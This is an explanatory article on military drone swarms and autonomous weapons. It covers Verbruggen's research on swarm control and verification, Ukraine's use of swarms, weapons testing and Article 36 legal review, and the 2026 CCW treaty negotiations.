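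Timing matters especially in a swarm because the drones need time to coordinate after each command. If an operator orders a scattered swarm to gather, sees no immediate result and repeats the order, the drones may already have started to regroup, and the second command can split them further. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence", but waiting goes against most people's instincts in an emergency. Verbruggen concluded that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that require constant control or quick decisions, which include many military tasks.

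### Why checking each drone is not enough

Engineers can verify that every drone meets its specification and still not know what the group will do. Suppose each drone is programmed to fly towards the target and stay at least 20 metres from any other drone, and each passes its test. In a narrow valley, the drones might keep forcing one another off the only route, so that few arrive. Testing one drone at a time would not have revealed this fault, because no single drone has malfunctioned.

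Mathematical models of the whole swarm often fail to predict its behavior in practice because signals reach the drones at different times, no drone has complete information, and engineers program some randomness into each drone so that they do not all make the same move at once. The huge number of possible states also makes errors hard to find and reproduce.

In 2019 engineers tested most swarms in simulations or laboratories, without the noise and changing conditions that cause much of swarms' unpredictability. Some researchers suggested that an operator might be unable to stop a swarm that began to behave dangerously. Verbruggen nevertheless thought engineers might eventually solve the verification problem.

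### Strategic, legal and ethical consequences

Verbruggen warned that a swarm might not carry out its mission as the operator intended and could hit friendly forces or civilians, or start or escalate a conflict. If a swarm's own operator has trouble understanding what it is doing, an adversary will have even more trouble. An unarmed swarm that strays across a border may look like an attack, since people on the ground cannot tell whether the drones carry cameras or bombs.

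Swarms also complicate the precautions that IHL requires. Legal advisers normally assess an attack before launch, and the pilot of an aircraft or drone checks again before firing. Simple sensors and delayed signals make this second check harder for a swarm's operator. If the drones work out their own plan during the mission, no lawyer has assessed it beforehand. Verbruggen also saw a danger to civilians after the battle, because drones that are shot down may leave unexploded ordnance.

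Verbruggen identified two ethical dangers. Operators may feel less responsible for an outcome that many interacting machines produced, yet their superiors and the courts may hold them fully accountable for a weapon they could not fully control. She insisted that people must remain accountable, but questioned whether it was fair to put the whole burden on the operator.

### What the EU was funding

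The EU had an interest in both restricting autonomous weapons and developing military robots. The European Parliament had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems, while the EU had begun funding defence research directly in 2015. Verbruggen's *Supplementary documentation to European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Paper no. 65* listed 17 projects and calls for proposals that the EU funded or coordinated, and 15 other projects by European governments and companies. She cautioned that military secrecy made the lists incomplete and that some entries might not involve true swarms.

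Her paper looked more closely at four projects:

| Project | Years | Purpose | Attention to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMUT | 2015–17 | Aerial surveillance | A major theme; aimed to reduce the operator's workload |
| EuroSWARM | 2016–17 | Surveillance with mobile and fixed sensors | Apparently not central |
| ROBORDER | 2017–21 | Border surveillance | One paper on virtual and augmented reality controls; most others on communications |
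| Ocean2020 | 2018–21 | Maritime surveillance | Ethics page covered the research itself, not military use |

Ocean2020 alone received €35 million of a €90 million defence research programme. A leaked ethical review of ROBORDER considered whether the technology might spread to others, but not the ethics of EU states using it.

None of the EU projects developed an armed swarm, and the rules of the planned European Defence Fund excluded LAWS, but European industry still pursued armed swarms. One group of companies and institutes had proposed simulating swarms that attack air defences. Outside the EU programmes, the missile maker MBDA was working on gliding weapons for swarm attacks, and two European fighter aircraft projects planned to include drone swarms.

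Verbruggen addressed her recommendations to two EU bodies. She wanted the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to bring technical and military experts on swarms into the CCW talks. She argued that diplomats should treat swarms as platforms, not munitions, because drones that keep reacting to one another after launch require some continuing human control. She also wanted diplomats to consider how much freedom the drones have within the group, even when a person has chosen the target.

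Verbruggen argued that the European Commission's new defence industry department should make human control a central part of the research it funded. Better interfaces could reduce operators' mental load, and software could simulate the effect of a command before they send it. She also called for more realistic tests, more detailed ethical guidance for applicants and clearer practice on the legal review of new weapons. Because the department came under the commissioner for the internal market, she feared that it would put industry's interests ahead of humanitarian ones, and she urged it to work closely with diplomats.

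### Nagorno-Karabakh and the comparison with weapons of mass destruction

Armenia and Azerbaijan used large numbers of drones and loitering weapons in their six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020. Many journalists and analysts described these as swarms. Verbruggen (2021) disagreed in *Drone swarms*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, because people had steered the drones by remote control or programmed them in advance, and the drones did not communicate with one another. In *Beyond the buzz*, her 2020 primer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, she had likewise expected AI to bring more drones into battle than before only "eventually".

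Tests supported her caution. In December 2020 the US military's Golden Horde programme tried swarming software on just two weapons, which used a playbook of tactics and bombed the wrong target.

She still wanted arms control experts to start work. A technology is hard to regulate before negotiators know its effects, and harder once armed forces depend on it. Most treaties limit individual weapons, but the danger of a swarm comes from how its units interact. Verbruggen therefore called for new concepts that deal with networks.

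In a piece for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy West Point, Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on unmanned systems, argued that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Two treaties that restrict such weapons on the seabed and in outer space would then apply to swarms, and governments could use their existing measures against proliferation.

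Kallenborn's argument rests partly on scale. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and he reasoned that a group of that size could cause mass casualties if every drone carried a bomb. But Verbruggen pointed out that flying many drones at once does not make them a swarm. Pre-programmed drones carrying the same number of bombs might kill as many people, so scale alone does not justify a special category for autonomous swarms.

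Kallenborn also argued that the weapons are inherently indiscriminate. Larger swarms need more autonomy, and software would have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian or a wounded soldier, perhaps in poor visibility. He thought this might require near-human AI, which he considered unlikely in the near future, if ever. Progress in AI has weakened that forecast, although a cheap drone still has little room for a powerful computer. He conceded that warships at sea are easier to identify than people on land. "Inherently" is therefore too strong, because the danger to civilians also depends on the target and the place. A large armed swarm over a city fits his description much better than a few drones attacking a ship.

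### Swarms in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Verbruggen wrote that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away". In August 2025, Bates and Quick argued in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that drone swarming still did not exist. They blamed the Pentagon for concentrating on hardware and neglecting how drones should work together.

A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukraine was using swarms in combat. According to Cherevko's (2025) summary, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, an operator marks a search area and orders an attack once the drones have found the target. One drone scouts and plots a route. The others determine when to drop their bombs, and the software can adapt if a battery runs low. Three people can do work that previously took nine. One officer said his unit had used the system, made by the Ukrainian company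 Swarmer, more than 100 times.

These drones meet Verbruggen's definition, because they communicate, divide tasks and adapt as a group. Analysts considered this the first consistent use of swarms in combat, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. Her forecast was therefore wrong for small swarms, which arrived within about five years. Her account of the difficulties has held up better, since the Ukrainian drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

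The swarms were also small. Missions usually involved three drones and sometimes up to eight, while tests had used up to 25. With four states per drone, as in the illustration above, three drones have only 64 joint states and eight have 65,536. Success with groups of this size is weak evidence that one person could control hundreds.

More recently, Fink and Westlake (2026) reported in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software had supported over 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This figure sounds much larger than the earlier ones, but Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, and the total does not show how many of the missions involved drones acting as a group. They also stress that a person confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. In the attacks that Cherevko describes, however, the drones choose the exact moment of release. The operator may therefore give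 approval too early to account for a civilian who walks into the area afterwards.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine had used true swarms on a large scale by August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but they generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Ukraine struck Russian air bases with 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but those drones did not operate as a swarm either.

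A test in Maryland shows that the label "swarm" can mislead. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article by the news agency, describes five drones from the company Auterion attacking a tank with chalk instead of explosives. The operator chose five points on the tank from the lead drone's camera image and pressed one button, and the drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves. The test demonstrates autonomous guidance, but drones that each fly to their own point need little coordination.

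The United States is now organising its forces around such systems. In September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The Pentagon says the software will reduce the operator's workload, but it has not yet published results from the industry trials that began in January.

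## Testing, legal review and regulation of autonomous weapons

Trials like the Pentagon's are part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Verbruggen wrote a chapter, "No, Not That Verification", on the difficulties of applying these checks to AI in weapons. It appeared in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig.

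### Two meanings of verification

The chapter's title plays on two meanings of "verification": checking that a system meets its specification, as engineers do, and checking that a state keeps its promises, as arms-control inspectors do. CSET's *AI Verification* uses the word in the arms-control sense.

A weapon can pass its engineers' checks and still violate a treaty. If a treaty requires a person to approve every attack, a drone that attacks by itself violates it, even if the drone works exactly as specified. Another drone may comply by requiring an operator's approval for each attack, but its software may still propose the wrong targets.

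Engineers also distinguish verification from validation, which checks whether the system is fit for its purpose. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the tanks in a set of test images passes verification if that is what its specification requires, but it fails validation if the enemy hides its tanks under netting that appears in none of the images.

Software is harder to inspect than missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring radiation from their warheads. Physical measurements of a drone reveal much less, because the same drone may wait for approval before attacking in one software mode and attack by itself in another. A government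 could switch modes after the inspectors left, and few governments would let foreigners read the targeting software of a weapon in service.

### Why learning systems are hard to test

In a conventional test, engineers list the situations a system should handle, run it through them and compare the results with the specification. This works well if the list is fairly complete and the system reacts the same way each time. When people have written the software's rules, engineers can also read the code to see why a test failed.

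Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded in 2017 that systems that can adapt or learn would need new verification and validation procedures. A trained network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values adjusted during training, rather than on a list of rules that a tester could read. A tester may see it mistake a tractor for a tank without learning which other images would cause the same error. The specification is also difficult to write, since developers often use machine learning because they cannot describe a tank's appearance in every setting.

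Software that keeps learning in service may no longer behave like the version that engineers tested. The European Defence Agency's *Test, Validation, and Verification* calls testing every possible scenario unfeasible for such systems. Autonomous systems also alter the conditions of their own tests. For instance, a ground robot that turns left at the first junction meets different obstacles from one that turns right, so two runs of the same test may have little in common.

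Developers can freeze the software before release and retrain it only between versions, but they must then decide how much of the old test evidence applies to the new version. In a guidebook, the US Department of Defense (2025) advises programme managers to involve testers from the start, because developers keep refining a machine-learning model and testers must evaluate each refinement.

The guidebook also recommends complementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A proof can cover untested situations, but only for properties that engineers can state exactly. For example, they might prove that a drone's software never orders an attack outside a set area if its position data are correct. But they cannot prove that it never mistakes a tractor for a tank, because they have no exact definition of how either looks to a camera.

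The shortage of realistic data limits testing as well as training. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* calls for test data from conditions as close as possible to actual use, but accepts that testers may have to add synthetic data. Synthetic data can fill known gaps, but may omit camouflage or decoys that the testers did not think to simulate.

### How many trials would be enough

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from Verbruggen's chapter, gives an idea of the effort involved. Suppose an air force wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a loitering weapon attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the weapon would have a 0.999 chance of passing any one trial and a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row. The air force needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5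 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

It therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 trials in total. A weapon that meets the standard could still attack an average of up to ten wrong objects in 10,000 missions.

The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If the air force conducts half of its 3,000 trials in desert and half in forest, the 1,500 forest trials show only that the failure rate in forest is below about 1 in 500. None of the trials provide direct evidence about cities. Retraining also weakens the result, because a change that corrects one error may introduce another. Unless engineers can show that the new version behaves like the old one, they have to start the trials again.

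Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable, but it measures failures only in the simulated world. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the software can also use it deliberately and repeatedly, so the failure rate from the trials no longer predicts how often the software will fail in combat.

### Legal review under Article 36

Lawyers who review new weapons need the same evidence as commanders. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under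 its own rules.

Boulanin and Verbruggen published two SIPRI papers on these reviews in 2017. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* describes national procedures, and *Article 36 Reviews: Dealing with the Challenges Posed by Emerging Technologies* discusses the difficulties that new technology creates for reviewers.

Autonomy makes lawyers who review weapons more dependent on engineers. A soldier with a rifle decides whom to shoot, so a review of the rifle does not need to assess that decision. When software selects the target, reviewers need to know how reliably it distinguishes one object from another and where it fails. They cannot learn this from a manufacturer's description, so *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends tests that make legal review possible.

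If tests show that a weapon reliably distinguishes tanks from lorries in open desert, reviewers could approve it for deserts and forbid its use elsewhere until they have more evidence. If the developer then retrains the software, the reviewers must decide whether the update requires another review. Reviewing every small change would delay urgent corrections, but without further reviews the weapon in service could gradually become very different from the one they approved.

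*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* proposes continuing reviews during deployment and using accident reports to prevent similar accidents. It accepts that some initial accidents may be unavoidable, which means that civilians may be harmed before armed forces learn how to prevent them. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have a moral duty to test such weapons rigorously before deploying them. The two proposals are compatible as long as armed forces do not use later monitoring to excuse weak testing before deployment.

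Article 36 also leaves each state to judge its own weapons. It creates no international body to check the reviews and does not oblige states to publish them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged states to publish parts of their test procedures, consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and examine which practices could become binding (CNAS, 2024). Armed forces might accept testing rules more readily than bans, since they too want weapons that work. But such rules would not satisfy people who object to machines killing human beings, however reliable the machines are.

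### The 2017 recommendations

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended the SIPRI survey with eight recommendations for the newly formed Group of Governmental Experts. They advised diplomats to discuss autonomy in weapon systems instead of treating autonomous weapons as a general category, and to focus less on "full" autonomy and more on how autonomy changes human control. Diplomats debating fully autonomous weapons, which no army owns, can overlook the partly autonomous ones in the survey.

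The authors wanted the talks to cover swarms and intelligence processing as well as targeting. They asked for a realistic account of machine learning and for case studies connecting legal and ethical arguments to actual weapons. Makers of aircraft, cars and civilian robots could share their experience of defining autonomy, keeping people in control and testing systems.

In their last two recommendations, Boulanin and Verbruggen asked states to ensure that controls did not inhibit civilian innovation, and to look for ways to stop armed groups from turning civilian products into weapons. These aims can conflict. Export licences for small drones, for example, might hinder an armed group but would also burden farmers and surveyors.

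Describing autonomy by function is more accurate, but it makes a treaty harder to write. Negotiators who ban a category of weapons need only one definition, however hard it is to agree on. If they regulate functions, they have to specify which functions a machine may perform, against which targets and in which surroundings.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" seems to avoid part of this difficulty because it concerns what people must do, whatever the machine is called. Verbruggen noted in 2019 that the idea was appealing but that people had not agreed on what it entailed.

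Whether an attack is acceptable can depend on how meaningful control is interpreted. For example, a commander might send a loitering weapon to search an area for enemy radars for two hours. If meaningful control requires a person to approve each target, this attack is unacceptable. If it is enough for the commander to limit the area, the time and the type of target, and to understand how the weapon will behave there, the attack may be acceptable over open sea but not over a town. If the designers' choices and the decision to launch are enough, almost any existing weapon is under meaningful control.

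Governments can therefore endorse the phrase while intending to permit very different weapons. The ambiguity may help start negotiations, but a lawyer who has to approve or reject a particular weapon needs a more exact rule. Requiring a person to approve each target is the easiest rule to state, but it guarantees little if the operator has two seconds to decide and sees only a box labelled "tank".

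### Whether to ban autonomous weapons

The 2017 recommendations neither endorse nor reject a ban. In 2019 Verbruggen argued that effective governance was possible and that swarms required continuing human control, and in 2021 she called for arms-control concepts suited to networks. None of these proposals supports a comprehensive ban. In December 2020 she wrote "Where to draw the line? The problem of lethal autonomous weapon systems" for the Dutch United Nations association.

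Many supporters of a ban believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person. They also doubt that software can reliably apply the rules that protect civilians, and they want states to act before the weapons spread. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wanted a legally binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that the weapons could soon become widely accessible (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

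Supporters of relying on existing law point out that IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that Article 36 requires states to identify unlawful weapons before using them. They add that software does not panic or seek revenge, so it might eventually harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, in which case a ban could lead to more deaths.

Supporters of new rules reply that existing law lets governments assess their own weapons in secret. Investigators may also struggle to hold anyone responsible when software picked the target and no individual intended the result. The claim that machines will harm fewer civilians depends on test evidence that is hard to obtain, particularly for combat in cities. Such evidence would weaken the humanitarian case for a ban but would not affect the moral objection.

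New law could regulate autonomous weapons without banning them all. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Under its proposal, ships could keep using autonomous guns to shoot down missiles, a use that few people find morally troubling.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examined earlier attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible, but that specific limits might work. Parties to the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them. Autonomous weapons are more useful to armed forces than blinding lasers were, and violations would be harder to detect. A ban on weapons that target people therefore has a better chance than a ban on all autonomy, but it too would need a credible way to detect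 cheating.

### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

Most governments now want to move towards new rules. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). A resolution the following year opened informal consultations to all UN members, including states outside the CCW.

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Both resolutions had large majorities, but they are not binding, and the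 CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

On 5 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a text that defines LAWS, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, announced a consensus of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition kept the general category that Boulanin and Verbruggen had advised diplomats to stop using. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, called the experts' report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

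The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week.

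Løvold reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Some delegates then proposed weaker wording, and a draft emerged under which the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law, adding new rules only where necessary. The old argument about whether existing law is enough had become a dispute about the treaty's purpose.

During the final night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" whose legal force remained undecided. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold, and by half past three in the morning both terms had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They can still turn the result into a binding protocol, but they have not promised to do so, and Russia and the United States can each veto it.

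ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, however, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The agreement keeps the major military powers in the talks but places no new limits on weapons.

States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the CCW. Rauf compared this option to the Oslo Process, in which a group of governments wrote the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. He told Deen that a similar effort would depend on the results of the next two years and on whether the majority was willing to change forum. The participating states would not need consensus and could adopt stricter rules, but those rules would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined, and neither has joined the cluster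 munitions treaty.
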